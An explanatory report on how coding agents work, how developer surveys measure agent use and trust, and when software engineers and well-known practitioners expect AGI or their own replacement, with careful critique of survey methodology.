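# When software engineers expect AGI, and how coding agents have changed their work

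## Coding agents, AGI and timelines: what the terms mean

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, to do software work. It reads a project's files, edits them, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until the model marks the task as done. Software engineers began using such agents routinely during 2025 and 2026. Over the same two years, several well-known AI researchers moved their predictions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) earlier. AGI broadly means an AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work. Engineers are watching AI take over parts of their job, so others ask them how soon it will do everyone else's. Their answers are hard to compare because "AGI" has several definitions and a forecast may be anything from a guess at a year to a full set of probabilities.

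### One bug fix, step by step

OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), published when the company launched its Codex agent, includes a real bug report from astropy, a Python library for astronomers, as an example. The report concerns a function that should show which outputs of a mathematical model depend on which inputs. For two independent straight-line models, it correctly shows that each output depends only on its own input. When the same pair is part of a larger model, it wrongly shows that each line depends on both inputs. An engineer could give this report to an agent and ask for a fix.

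*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the program around the model, which engineers call the harness, assembles the text the model receives. This text contains general instructions, a list of available tools, the limits on what the agent may touch, any notes the project keeps for agents, the name of the current folder and, last, the engineer's bug report. The model then outputs either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, such as a command to search the files. If the model outputs a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the text and queries the model again.

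For the astropy bug, the agent's first tool call would probably search for the function's name, and the second would open the file that contains it. The agent might then run the example from the report to confirm the wrong answer. Next, it would edit the lines that combine nested models and run the project's tests. Suppose the nested case now works, but an older test fails because the edit broke another kind of model. The error message is added to the text like any other tool result, and on the next pass the model produces a second edit that handles both cases. The tests now pass, so the agent saves the change and opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that others review before it becomes part of the project. The model's last output is a short note on what changed, with no tool call, so the loop stops. An engineer then compares the new code with the old and either merges the change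 or sends it back.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* groups these steps into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. The loop ends when the model stops calling tools, which can happen before the bug is fixed. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Claude stops when it judges the task complete or needs more context. Passing tests support that judgement only for the cases they cover, and at the Codex launch OpenAI still called it essential for users to review all agent-written code by hand. A model can take in only so much text at once, and one turn can run to hundreds of tool calls, so the harness sometimes replaces the conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in a session can get lost when that happens.

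### From autocomplete to agents

Older tools would have left most of this work to the engineer. With autocomplete, the engineer finds the right file, starts typing a correction and accepts or rejects the tool's suggestion for the rest. With a chat assistant, the engineer pastes in the function, copies the suggested fix back into the file, runs the tests and pastes any new error into the chat. The loop is the same, but the engineer has to keep it going. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, therefore classify tools by who executes the work, not by how good the model is. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, make nearly the same distinction. For them, an agent works inside the code editor or the terminal (the text window where engineers type commands) and can change code directly,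 which rules out chat in a web browser.

Autocomplete based on language models dates from 2019, but most engineers first used it through GitHub Copilot. GitHub (2021) released a preview on 29 June 2021 that suggested single lines or whole functions, and opened it to everyone a year later. ChatGPT added conversation in November 2022. During 2023, open-source projects such as AutoGPT and Aider ran chat models in a loop with access to files, but the models were too weak to use this well. Quispe and Xu, in their history of the tools, report that the best model of the time solved 1.96% of tasks on SWE-bench, a test that uses real problems from public software projects. They date the first widely used agents to March 2024, when the start-up Cognition's Devin and the open-source SWE-agent appeared within weeks of each other.

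Coding agents reached the mass market between November 2024 and May 2025. The code editors Cursor and Windsurf added agent modes first, and Copilot did so in February 2025. That month, Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* introduced a terminal agent as a limited preview, which became generally available on 22 May. OpenAI released its terminal agent, Codex CLI, in April. On 16 May it added a cloud version that worked on several tasks in parallel, each in a separate copy of the project, and typically took one to 30 minutes per task. Google's Gemini CLI followed in June.

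By 2026 the old categories increasingly overlapped. *Agentic Education* (2026) notes that Copilot could edit many files and use the terminal on its own, that Cursor had grown from a chat-based assistant into a full agent, and that newer editors from Amazon and Google included agents as a core feature. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Twelve used Claude Code, seven used Copilot and four used Codex, with some using more than one.

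The agents of late 2026 also ask for permission less often. Under Claude Code's manual setting, the engineer approves each file edit and command. In current versions, terminal sessions start in an automatic setting, in which a second AI system reviews most actions in the background and blocks risky ones without asking anyone. Claude Code can also start subagents, which work separately on parts of a task and report back. Engineers can use it from the workplace chat program Slack as well as from the terminal.

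### Definitions of AGI

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, including original thought. He has proposed an "Einstein test" for original thought. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, says the test would give an AI only the science that existed before Einstein's breakthroughs and require it to derive them without help. In October 2026 Hassabis told the *Wall Street Journal* that AGI was two to three years away, a forecast that Kanchwala (2026) also reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. In June his forecast had been three to five years, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). 程 also remarks in passing that a competitor's AGI had arrived the month before, so by a loose enough standard AGI already exists.

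Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, distinguishes two kinds of AGI. "Minimal AGI" can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. "Full AGI" can do everything human minds have managed, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. In an interview reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg gave even odds of minimal AGI by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it. A headline about "Legg's AGI forecast" could therefore fairly use either about 2028 or a date between 2031 and 2034.

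Other definitions are based on paid work. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts and people with a strong forecasting record, gives a detailed one. The AI must be on sale. It must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Because of this cost limit, a system that could do every office job at twenty times the wage would count as AGI for Legg and Hassabis but not under this definition.

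The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario "AI 2027", defines AGI in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. People who expect exactly the same course of events could disagree by several years about when AGI will arrive, depending on whether their standard is Legg's typical person or Hassabis's Einstein.

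### Replacing programmers, replacing researchers

Engineers often have in mind the narrower question of when AI will be able to do their own job. The AI Futures Project has a separate term for that, the "Automated Coder". In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define it by a forced choice in which the leading AI company, if it had to do without either its human programmers or its coding AI, would give up the programmers. They first estimated its arrival from time horizons, the length of task, measured in skilled humans' working time, that an AI can complete at a stated success rate. The definition compares AI without engineers to engineers without AI. A company could therefore pass that point and still keep every engineer, because the two together may do better than either alone.

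Another term, "Superhuman AI Researcher", applies the same kind of comparison to research staff: the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Besides coding, research requires deciding which experiments are worth running, a skill the group calls research taste. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that such a system would likely arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development by much. They gave only a 35–65% chance that AGI, which they define as AI better than top experts at virtually everything, would arrive before 2028.

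These events could come years apart. An AI might write all of a company's software and still be poor at negotiating a contract or teaching a class. Programmers might also keep their jobs for some time after AGI arrives, if firms are slow to reorganise or customers want a person to be responsible for the code. An engineer's forecast of when programming jobs will disappear therefore doesn't tell us when they expect AGI, or vice versa.

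### What a timeline is

In discussions of AI, a timeline is a person's estimate of when some level of AI will arrive. Most people who have thought about it spread their probability over many years rather than choosing one. The spread is usually summarized by its median, the date by which the person thinks the chance of arrival reaches 50%. Two engineers can give the same median and still differ widely on how likely AI is to arrive much earlier or much later.

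| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer A | 2028 | 2040 | not before 2100 |
| Engineer B | 2036 | 2040 | 2045 |

Both would answer "2040", their median, to a survey that asked for one year. But A sees a one-in-ten chance that AGI is here by 2028 and also takes seriously the possibility that it will not come this century, while B gives little weight to either. The 10% date may well be more useful than the median to somebody deciding whether to retrain, or to a government deciding whether to prepare. Careless quotation could lead one article to report that A thinks AGI may be two years off and another to report that A does not expect it until 2040.

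Real forecasts also carry conditions. The experts the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026 gave a median date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Those figures assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Multiplying by that 80% lowers the chances to about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so AGI becomes more likely than not some years after 2050. This calculation is rough because it combines the medians of separate answers. The question also asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be later than when AGI first exists.

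### Why ask engineers, and which ones

Engineers' views on AGI attract interest partly because their field adopted agents early. Huang and colleagues cite 2025 survey figures showing that about half of professional developers used AI tools daily and a quarter used agents at least weekly. Many engineers have therefore watched these systems succeed and fail on work they understand well. Their views also attract interest because AI laboratories need code to train models and run experiments, so a tool that speeds up their engineers could bring the next model sooner. Whether progress in coding is good evidence about AGI is a separate question.

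In this report, a practising engineer is anyone paid to build, test or maintain software, whatever their job title. This includes engineers at AI laboratories, although they see unreleased models and often have a financial stake in them. It excludes students, hobbyists and executives who no longer work on code, as well as Hassabis and Legg. Researchers use different criteria. Huang and colleagues required three years of professional experience and recruited most of their participants from GitHub users active around AI projects. Salerno and colleagues set no minimum, and about a tenth of their 115 survey respondents had two years' experience or less. Both teams accepted only people who had already used an agent, so their results don't cover engineers who have never tried one.

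## Surveys of how developers use and trust coding agents

Surveys open to all developers can show, at least roughly, how many use agents. The best known is the annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, which drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries in 2026. Stack Overflow (2026) reported that 62% of respondents liked using AI. It also reported that the share with some trust in AI output had risen from 31% to 87% in a year, but the two figures come from different questions, so they don't show whether trust increased. The evidence that developers use agents more than they did in 2025 is much stronger, although surveys disagree widely about how many do.

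### The 2026 Stack Overflow survey

The questionnaire had 103 questions, and fewer than half of the respondents answered those on attitudes to AI. The question on how favourably they saw AI tools got 14,428 responses, and the one on trust got 14,304. Several of the other percentages describe only people who already use AI.

In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 73% of people who use AI coding assistants or agents do so every day. Among AI users, 66% work with coding agents and 63% with chatbots. If the 66% and the 73% count the same tools, about 48% of AI users (0.66 × 0.73) use a coding assistant or agent daily. The share for agents alone may be lower, because "assistants" could include autocomplete. The most popular agents were Claude Code (66%) and GitHub Copilot (59%), apparently as shares of agent users.

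The company also asked how many hours a day people spend with AI tools. 31% chose four hours or more, 24% two to four hours, and 26% one to two hours, which Stack Overflow says are shares of daily users. They add up to 81%, which is probably the basis for the results page's claim that 80% of *respondents* use AI for at least an hour a day. If so, that figure covers only daily users.

Of the 14,428 respondents, 31.6% were very favourable and 30.4% somewhat favourable, which gives the advertised 62%. Another 21.5% were unfavourable. Among daily users, 71% were favourable. A year earlier, Stack Overflow (2025) found 59.7% favourable and 20.4% unfavourable, so both shares grew by a point or two while the undecided share shrank. The "very favourable" share seems to have grown more, from 22.9% to 31.6%, but the next answer down had changed from "favorable" to "somewhat favorable". A developer who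 ticked "favorable" in 2025 might have found "somewhat" too weak in 2026 and chosen "very favourable" instead.

Among people who develop with AI, 67% use it to generate code in areas they know and 61% use it to debug. Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, the live systems customers use. Stack Overflow takes this as a sign that developers keep AI away from production. That is plausible, since tests and review can catch a bad edit before release, while a bad command on a live server can do damage immediately. But many developers never work on production servers, with or without AI, which would also lower the figure.

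The 2025 survey asked developers about their intentions and reported that 76% did not plan to use AI for deployment and monitoring. That is a share of the 25,349 people who ruled out AI for at least one task. It comes to about 19,200 people, which is still a majority, at roughly 58%, of the 33,000 or so who answered the neighbouring questions on AI. By the same calculation, about 53% ruled out AI for project planning and only 22% for writing code.

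In the 2026 survey, 22.2% of 18,876 respondents said they were happy at work, 45.1% called themselves complacent and 32.6% were not happy. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reported that 24% were happy in 2025 and 20% in 2024. The happy share rose and then fell slightly while AI use kept growing, so these figures are little evidence that agents make developers more or less happy. The top reasons for satisfaction in 2025 were autonomy and trust, pay, and solving real problems.

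Stack Overflow says the share of freelance or self-employed respondents jumped from 3.9% to 10.5%, and suggests that agents contributed by making it easier to work alone. But its own announcement says the share of freelancers, contractors and self-employed people stayed about the same. The share who answered "just me" when asked the size of their organisation rose instead. More freelancers may have set up one-person companies, or more of them may have answered the question about size.

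### The claimed rise in trust

In 2025, Stack Overflow asked respondents how much they trusted the accuracy of AI output. Of 33,244 respondents, 3.1% highly trusted it, 29.6% somewhat trusted it, 26.1% somewhat distrusted it and 19.6% highly distrusted it. The remaining fifth presumably chose the neutral answer, which the company's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) describes as new in 2025. In 2026, Stack Overflow replaced this scale with six statements about when people trust AI. The table lists them from the broadest trust to the narrowest, not by popularity.

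| Answer in 2026 | Share of 14,304 | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% | 22.9% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% | 39.2% |
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% | 87.2% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% | 99.5% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI | 0.5% | 100% |

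The advertised 87% is the total of the first four rows, so it includes everyone who trusts AI under any condition. An engineer might let an agent fix small bugs but read every line and run every test because the code is often wrong. In 2025, this engineer could reasonably have ticked "somewhat distrust". In 2026, the natural choice is "I trust it when I can easily verify the output", which puts the engineer in the 87% without any change of opinion. The 2026 survey also had no neutral answer, and four of its five substantive answers counted as trust.

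Someone who "somewhat trusts" AI might well choose the verification answer, so it would be just as wrong to stop at the second row and report that trust had fallen from 33% to 23%. The statements also overlap. A developer may trust AI both for low-risk tasks and whenever the output is easy to check, but could pick only one answer, so more than 48% probably trust output they can verify. The results page says that 48% trust AI only for "low risk, easily verifiable tasks", but low-risk tasks were a separate answer, chosen by 16.3%.

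Even the starting figure of 31% is uncertain. The 2025 results page gives 33%, and the announcement of the same survey gave 29%.

Still, the new question is more useful than the old one for understanding how people work with agents. A single scale from trust to distrust can't show how an engineer's trust depends on the task and on how easily they can catch a mistake. By far the most common position among respondents is to trust AI when they can check its work, and only 6.6% would rely on it for important decisions.

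A question about worry is a better test of change over time, because the company repeated it in nearly the same form. In 2025, 87% of 28,930 respondents agreed that they were concerned about the accuracy of information from AI agents, and 57% of all respondents agreed strongly. In a smaller survey in April 2026, 82% agreed, and 47% of all respondents answered "definitely". Worry had eased a little but remained very common. Concern about accuracy and some trust in AI can both be at 87%, because someone who trusts only the output they can check usually worries about the rest.

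### Daily agent use, from 14% to 37%

About 1,100 developers and other workers took the April survey, a short one run between annual editions. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) compares their answers with those from 2025. The share using AI agents at work every day rose from 14% to 37%, and the share using them at all rose from 31% to 59%.

The samples differ greatly in size. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that the 2025 survey ran from 29 May to 23 June and drew 49,009 responses. Of those respondents, 31,877 answered the question on agents. A random sample of 1,100 would have a margin of error of about three points, far less than the 23-point rise. A different mix of jobs doesn't explain the rise either. Daily use was 15% among professional developers in 2025 and 40% among full-stack developers, the largest group in the pulse survey, so daily use grew about as much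 among developers as in the whole sample.

Self-selection is a more serious problem, because a short survey about agents is likely to attract people who use them. If daily users were twice as likely as everyone else to respond, their true share would be about 23%, still well above 14%. To account for the whole rise, they would have to be about 3.6 times as likely to respond, assuming the 2025 survey had no such bias. That seems unlikely, though self-selection may well account for some of the 23-point rise.

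The wording is another possible source of exaggeration. The 2025 questionnaire defined agents as software that works with "minimal to no direct human intervention", which a strict reader might take to exclude a coding agent that asks permission for every edit. The published chart of the pulse survey shows the question without this definition. If respondents did not see the definition, some may have counted tools they would have left out a year earlier.

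The figures for people who do not use agents are unreliable. In the chart, 37% of the 2025 respondents used other AI tools instead of agents and 14% used no AI. But on the 2025 results page, 38% had no plans to use agents and 14% used AI only for autocomplete or as a copilot. The 2025 numbers in the chart seem to have the wrong labels. The apparent rise in people who avoid AI, from 14% to 21%, is therefore not evidence of a real change.

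Stack Overflow also emphasizes executives, half of whom said they used agents daily. All the percentages for that group are multiples of one fourteenth, so it could be as small as 14 people.

A chart in Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* shows how often people in the April pulse survey let agents complete tasks without intervening. The largest group, 36%, never do, and review everything before an agent opens or changes a file. Another 24% rarely do, 19% allow it for simple tasks, and 15% often let agents work alone but watch closely. Only 6% let them work for long periods without intervening. Newer default settings that ask for approval less often may have changed these habits since.

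People who use AI more also seem to trust it more. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that in an earlier pulse survey on learning, 38% of daily AI users named lack of trust as a barrier, compared with 47% of weekly users. Daily use may build trust, or people who already trust AI may use it daily. Either way, a survey with more daily users will tend to show more trust, even if no individual has become more trusting.

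### Other samples

JetBrains, which sells code editors and its own coding agent, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% used agents at work at least weekly and 68% did so daily. The company set quotas to match each region's estimated share of the world's developers, then weighted the answers by region, employment status, programming language and familiarity with JetBrains products. The weighting corrects for having too many JetBrains customers in the sample, for instance, but not for having too many people who like AI.

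| Survey | When | Who the percentage describes | Daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, annual | May–June 2025 | 31,877 respondents | 14% |
| Stack Overflow, pulse | April 2026 | About 1,100 respondents | 37% |
| JetBrains | May–July 2026 | Over 15,000 professional developers | 68% |
| Stack Overflow, annual | 2026 | Only users of coding assistants or agents | 73% |

The pulse survey and the JetBrains survey were at most a few months apart, yet their figures differ by 31 points for daily use and 40 points for use at least weekly (50% against 90%). Some of this may be real growth. In JetBrains' own surveys, use of Claude Code rose from 18% of developers in January to 39% in May–July, and use of OpenAI's Codex rose from 3% to 16%. The rest probably comes from differences in who took part and what they counted as an agent. The surveys support only a rough estimate that between a third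 and two-thirds of the world's developers used agents daily in mid-2026, and even that range assumes that neither sample is badly skewed.

The State of Web Dev AI survey, from Devographics, the group behind the State of JavaScript surveys, asked developers to estimate how much of their code AI writes. *The Hype Meets the Data* (Askayo, 2026) reports that the average estimate among 7,258 web developers was 56%, up from 28% in 2025. These are guesses, since few people keep count, and respondents may differ on whether a line that AI drafted and a person rewrote counts as AI's. The figure is an average of people's percentages, not a share of all code. If one developer writes 100 lines, 90 of them with AI, and another writes 1,000 lines, 100 of them with AI, their average is 50%, but AI wrote only 17% of the lines.

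Some of the doubling could also come from a change in who answered. Less experienced developers reported relying on AI more, so a less experienced sample would raise the average even if nobody had changed how they work. Askayo had publicised the open survey on a personal blog a month earlier, and this kind of recruitment tends to attract people who read about AI and have something to say about it. The doubling is large enough that a real increase is still the most likely explanation, but the 56% figure itself deserves little weight.

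Sonar surveyed over 1,100 developers in October 2025. Its *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* (2026) concludes that faster code generation has not brought the large productivity gains many expected, because developers now spend their effort on verifying code. Sonar sells products that address this problem by checking code for bugs and security flaws, and it recruited respondents partly through its own community forum, whose members probably care more than most about checking code. The conclusion may still be right. In the 2025 Stack Overflow survey, 66% of 31,476 respondents complained of AI solutions that were almost right, and 45% said that debugging AI-generated code took more time. Controlled trials are needed to determine whether developers who use agents finish sooner, since people can misjudge their own speed.

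Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest. It licenses its archive of answers to AI developers and offers companies a knowledge base for their AI tools, promoting both as ways to make AI more trustworthy. On its results page, the company claims that 93% of respondents think verifying AI answers "comes down to citing your sources". The 13,945 respondents had in fact rated how important cited sources were, and the 93% includes 14% who found them only "somewhat important". Developers can also verify code without citations, by running tests.

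### What self-selection could change

The Stack Overflow survey does not use a random sample. As Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains, the company promotes the survey mainly through its own site, blog and email list, so frequent visitors are more likely to take part. The results could understate AI use, because developers who now ask an agent instead of searching the site are less likely to see the invitation. They could also overstate it, because people with no interest in AI may give up when they reach the questions about AI.

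The second problem may have grown. In 2025, 68% of respondents answered the question about how favourably they saw AI, but in 2026 only 47% did, and the number of answers fell from 33,412 to 14,428. In 2026, 8,949 people had a favourable view, which is 62% of those who answered. Among everyone who took part, the share could be anywhere from 29%, if nobody who skipped the question saw AI favourably, to 82%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but a rise from 60% to 62% is small compared with that range.

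Changes in wording also make the survey's 2026 results hard to compare with earlier years, even for the simplest trend, the share of professional developers who use any AI. Up to 2025, the survey asked whether people used AI tools "in your development process". The 2026 version asks about tools or agents "in your role at work" and lists the kinds of tool. It also no longer asks whether someone is a developer by profession, so Our World in Data counts those who create code as a primary part of their job.

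The growth in agent use is too large for either problem to explain easily, and it appears in both Stack Overflow's and JetBrains' figures, although the two companies recruit respondents differently and sell different products. The finding that few developers trust AI with important decisions is even more robust. For the true share to be half instead of 6.6%, people with that much trust would have to be about 14 times less likely than everyone else to answer. But respondents decided for themselves what counted as an important decision. An engineer who lets an agent write most of a payment system, but personally chooses the design and approves the release, could truthfully say that they don't trust AI with important decisions.

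## When engineers expect AGI or their own replacement

Nobody seems to have published a representative poll of when software engineers expect AGI. The nearest thing is JetBrains' 2025 survey of 24,534 developers. JetBrains promises "predictions on AGI" on the front page of its *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025), but its written summary, *The State of Developer Ecosystem 2025* (2025), gives no AGI figures and says only that developers feel a mix of optimism, curiosity and anxiety about AI's growing role in society.

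The evidence on when engineers expect AGI is therefore indirect, and comes from their answers about jobs and from public statements by a few well-known engineers. AI researchers and professional forecasters have given dates, but a small change in the question can move their median answer by decades.

### Is AI a threat to your job?

In 2024, Stack Overflow began asking developers whether they believed AI was a threat to their current job. Stack Overflow (2024) reported that 70% of professionals said no and 18% were unsure, which leaves about 12% who said yes, the same figure given in Slashdot's *Coders Don't Fear AI, Reports Stack Overflow's Massive 2024 Survey*. A year later, the share of developers who said no fell from 68% to 64%, according to Tech Brew (2025). Its 2024 figure is 68% rather than 70%, presumably because it includes students and others who don't program for a living.

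A retrospective that Stack Overflow published in October 2026 reports that the share of people learning to code who were not worried rose from 57.9% in 2024 to 63.6% in 2025, while the share who were worried stayed at 15%. The article may have compared learners in 2024 with all respondents in 2025, because 63.6% rounds to the 64% that Tech Brew reported for developers in general. If so, the figures do not show a trend among learners, and the share of all respondents who saw a threat rose from about 12% to 15%.

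Either way, the change was small. Chance alone can't explain a fall of four points among tens of thousands of people, but a different mix of respondents could, since the number of responses fell from more than 65,000 to 49,009. Yepis, who spoke to Tech Brew for Stack Overflow, thought developers had become warier about which parts of their job would change over the next three to five years. Developers can worry about that without expecting to lose their jobs.

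The 2025 answers also date from May and June, when coding agents were just reaching the mass market. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), only 4.4% of 33,230 respondents said their AI tools handled complex tasks very well, and about 40% called the tools bad or very poor at them. Developers with such tools had little reason to feel threatened, so their answers are a poor guide to what they would say about the agents of late 2026.

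Even an up-to-date answer about whether AI threatens an engineer's current job would be weak evidence of when they expect AGI. An engineer who retires next year might expect AGI in 2029 and truthfully say that AI is no threat to their job. Another might think AGI is fifty years away and still consider AI a threat, because their manager has read that it can write code and now plans to halve the team.

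### Will AI replace programmers?

JetBrains asked about this more directly in 2023, when it gave developers several statements about the future of AI-generated code and asked whether they agreed. JetBrains' *Artificial Intelligence* reports that 13% were confident AI would fully write code in place of developers. About a third believed software engineering would turn into prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI, and three in five expected AI tools to change the job market radically. JetBrains doesn't mention a time limit, so the 13% could include people who expected this by 2030 and people who expected it in the next century. It also asked these questions only of people who chose to continue after the main survey, who were probably more interested in AI than most.

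The 2023 survey mentioned AGI, but its published result is about danger, with fewer than a fifth of respondents worried that AGI would become hostile to humans.

JetBrains also asked developers which activities they would hand over to an AI assistant if it performed like a human. They were most willing to delegate routine work such as documentation, and preferred to write, understand and debug code themselves. Writing code was also the activity they enjoyed most. Some of the doubt about replacement may therefore reflect what developers want as well as what they expect.

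People sometimes mistake forecasts of survey results for the results themselves. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events, the JetBrains community contributed a series of questions about what developers would think, including how many would agree in 2025 that AI will "eventually take over the coding process, fully replacing human developers". Metaculus' *What percentage of developers will agree with the statement that AI will* (2025) shows an estimate of 37.6% from nine forecasters. For 2026, Metaculus' *What percentage of developers in 2026 will believe that AI will eventually* shows 17.8% from 143 forecasters. The estimate could have fallen without any developers changing their minds, because a much larger group made the second forecast and its members may have known the 2025 survey results. The 2026 page also lists the ambiguity of "eventually" as a source of uncertainty.

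Forecasters in the same series expected far more developers to worry about their jobs than to believe in full replacement. In an early Metaculus forecast, only five people had given estimates, which put the share of developers concerned in 2025 that AI coding would reduce demand for professionals at 67.8%. In Metaculus' *What percentage of developers will feel completely or very secure*, 141 forecasters expected 28.6% to feel this secure in their jobs in 2026.

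For *State of Devs 2026* (2026), Devographics asked developers between July and September how likely they were to have to change careers within five years for reasons beyond their control. Of 5,334 respondents, 26% thought this somewhat or very likely, 24% thought it about even and 50% thought it unlikely. Unlike the JetBrains statements, this question has a time limit, but it doesn't mention AI, and a recession or an illness could also force someone out. Nearly one in ten respondents had been laid off in the previous nine months, and many of them may have been thinking of the job market. The question could also miss people with very short timelines, because an engineer who expects AI to write all code by 2028, and plans to spend the following years directing agents, would have answered "unlikely".

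Respondents to the same survey were more negative about AI than Stack Overflow's respondents that year. In the published chart's counts, 50% were positive about AI and 39% negative (49% and 42% in the accompanying text), while Stack Overflow found 62% favourable and 21.5% unfavourable. Two large surveys of developers can evidently attract quite different people. Some people dislike AI because they expect it to take their jobs soon, so disliking it doesn't imply expecting a long timeline.

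Fear of displacement was even more common in the State of Web Dev AI survey, also from Devographics. According to CyberMaterial, nearly half of the survey's 7,258 respondents feared that AI would displace their jobs, about three times the share who saw AI as a threat to their jobs in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey. The difference is probably due partly to how much agents improved between the two surveys and partly to the sample. The organisers warn of self-selection in a passage reproduced in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey*. The result also doesn't show how many respondents expected to be displaced, because people can fear something they think is unlikely.

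Anthropic's Economic Index of June 2026 found that over 35% of respondents expected AI to be able to do most of their work within a year. This figure covers all respondents, not just engineers. An engineer who spends most of the week writing code could also expect this and still expect to keep their job, if the rest of the work still needs a person.

In 2025, Stack Overflow asked developers when they would still want another person's help if AI could do most coding tasks. Only 4.3% of 29,163 respondents thought they would no longer need people's help. Three-quarters would ask a person when they didn't trust the AI's answer, and 62% would when they had ethical or security concerns. Most developers can apparently imagine AI doing the coding while people still work together on software. But the question encouraged this result by offering eight reasons to ask a person and only one option for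 not needing help.

Developers' choices about what to learn suggest the same thing. In JetBrains' 2025 survey, 68% expected employers to require skill with AI tools in the near future, which assumes that employers will still be hiring. In Stack Overflow's 2026 announcement, 79% of those learning something new wanted to improve their AI skills and 52% were learning new coding skills. Few people would learn a programming language if they were sure that programming jobs would be gone in two years, though they might well do so if they thought there was a 30% chance of it.

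Together, these surveys suggest that most developers did not expect to be forced out of their careers soon, but that a sizeable minority did. None of the surveys can be used to calculate a median date for AGI.

### What well-known engineers have said

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, is one of the few engineers to have publicly given a date for AGI. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said it was about a decade away. He defined AGI as a system that could do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person, though for practical purposes he limited this to work done on a computer. He said it would take that long because models could not keep learning from experience as an employee does and were still poor at operating a computer. He had also found coding agents of little help with a small, unusual program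 he had just written for training language models, because it was unlike the code they had learned from.

Two months later, in December, Karpathy wrote on X that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. In January 2026 he wrote that he had produced about 80% of his code by hand or with autocomplete in November, but that agents were writing about 80% of it by December. He called this the biggest change to how he worked in about two decades of programming, but warned that the models still made wrong assumptions and carried on without checking them. Neither post gave a new date for AGI. The change is consistent with his earlier forecast, because an agent can become much better at writing code without gaining the ability to learn on the job.

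In January 2025, Simon Willison, a co-creator of the Django web framework, predicted that AI agents would again fail to take off that year, except in coding and research. A year later he predicted that by the end of 2026 nobody would be able to deny that language models write good code. He also expected typing code by hand to become as obsolete as punch cards within six years. But he expected software engineering to remain an enormous career, so quoting only his forecast about typing could wrongly suggest that he expected programmers to be replaced.

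In his March 2025 essay *Revenge of the Junior Developer*, Steve Yegge, a former Amazon and Google engineer, predicted that engineers would soon be running several coding agents at once and, by 2026, fleets of them. At the time, he worked for Sourcegraph, a company that sold AI coding tools. His forecast was about how programmers would work and gave no date for AGI. On 1 January 2026 he released Gas Town, a program for running 20 to 30 coding agents together. It showed that an enthusiast could run such a fleet, but not that engineers in general worked this way.

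Armin Ronacher, who created the Flask web framework, responded in September 2025 to the claim that AI would soon write 90% of all code. He wrote that AI was already writing more than 90% of the code for one new project at his company. He did not know whether that would become true of code in general, and he stressed that he remained responsible for every line. He still made the design decisions himself because agents could easily produce a system that seemed to work but behaved unpredictably under load. This evidence, too, comes from a single project, and because the project was new, the agent had no existing code to break.

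Mike Judge, a software engineer with decades of experience, adopted AI coding tools early and was a fan of them until the summer of 2025, when a study of developers' productivity by the evaluation group METR made him doubt them. In *Where's the Shovelware?*, also from September 2025, he argued that if AI made programmers several times more productive, there should be a flood of new apps, games and websites. His charts of new releases showed no such flood. This was a good test of the claims being made at the time, but his figures end before the improvement that Karpathy described. The test can be repeated with activity records from 2026.

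*The Future of Software Engineering with AI* (Orosz, 2026) reported that other experienced engineers also saw the industry changing faster than before. This was the general view at two events in February 2026, a summit in San Francisco and a 50-person workshop in Utah. The agreement was about the pace of change in software, so people who expected AGI in 2028 and people who expected it in 2060 could both have shared it.

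Karpathy was the only one of the five named engineers who gave a date for AGI in these statements. The others were talking about programming, a subject on which they had much better evidence.

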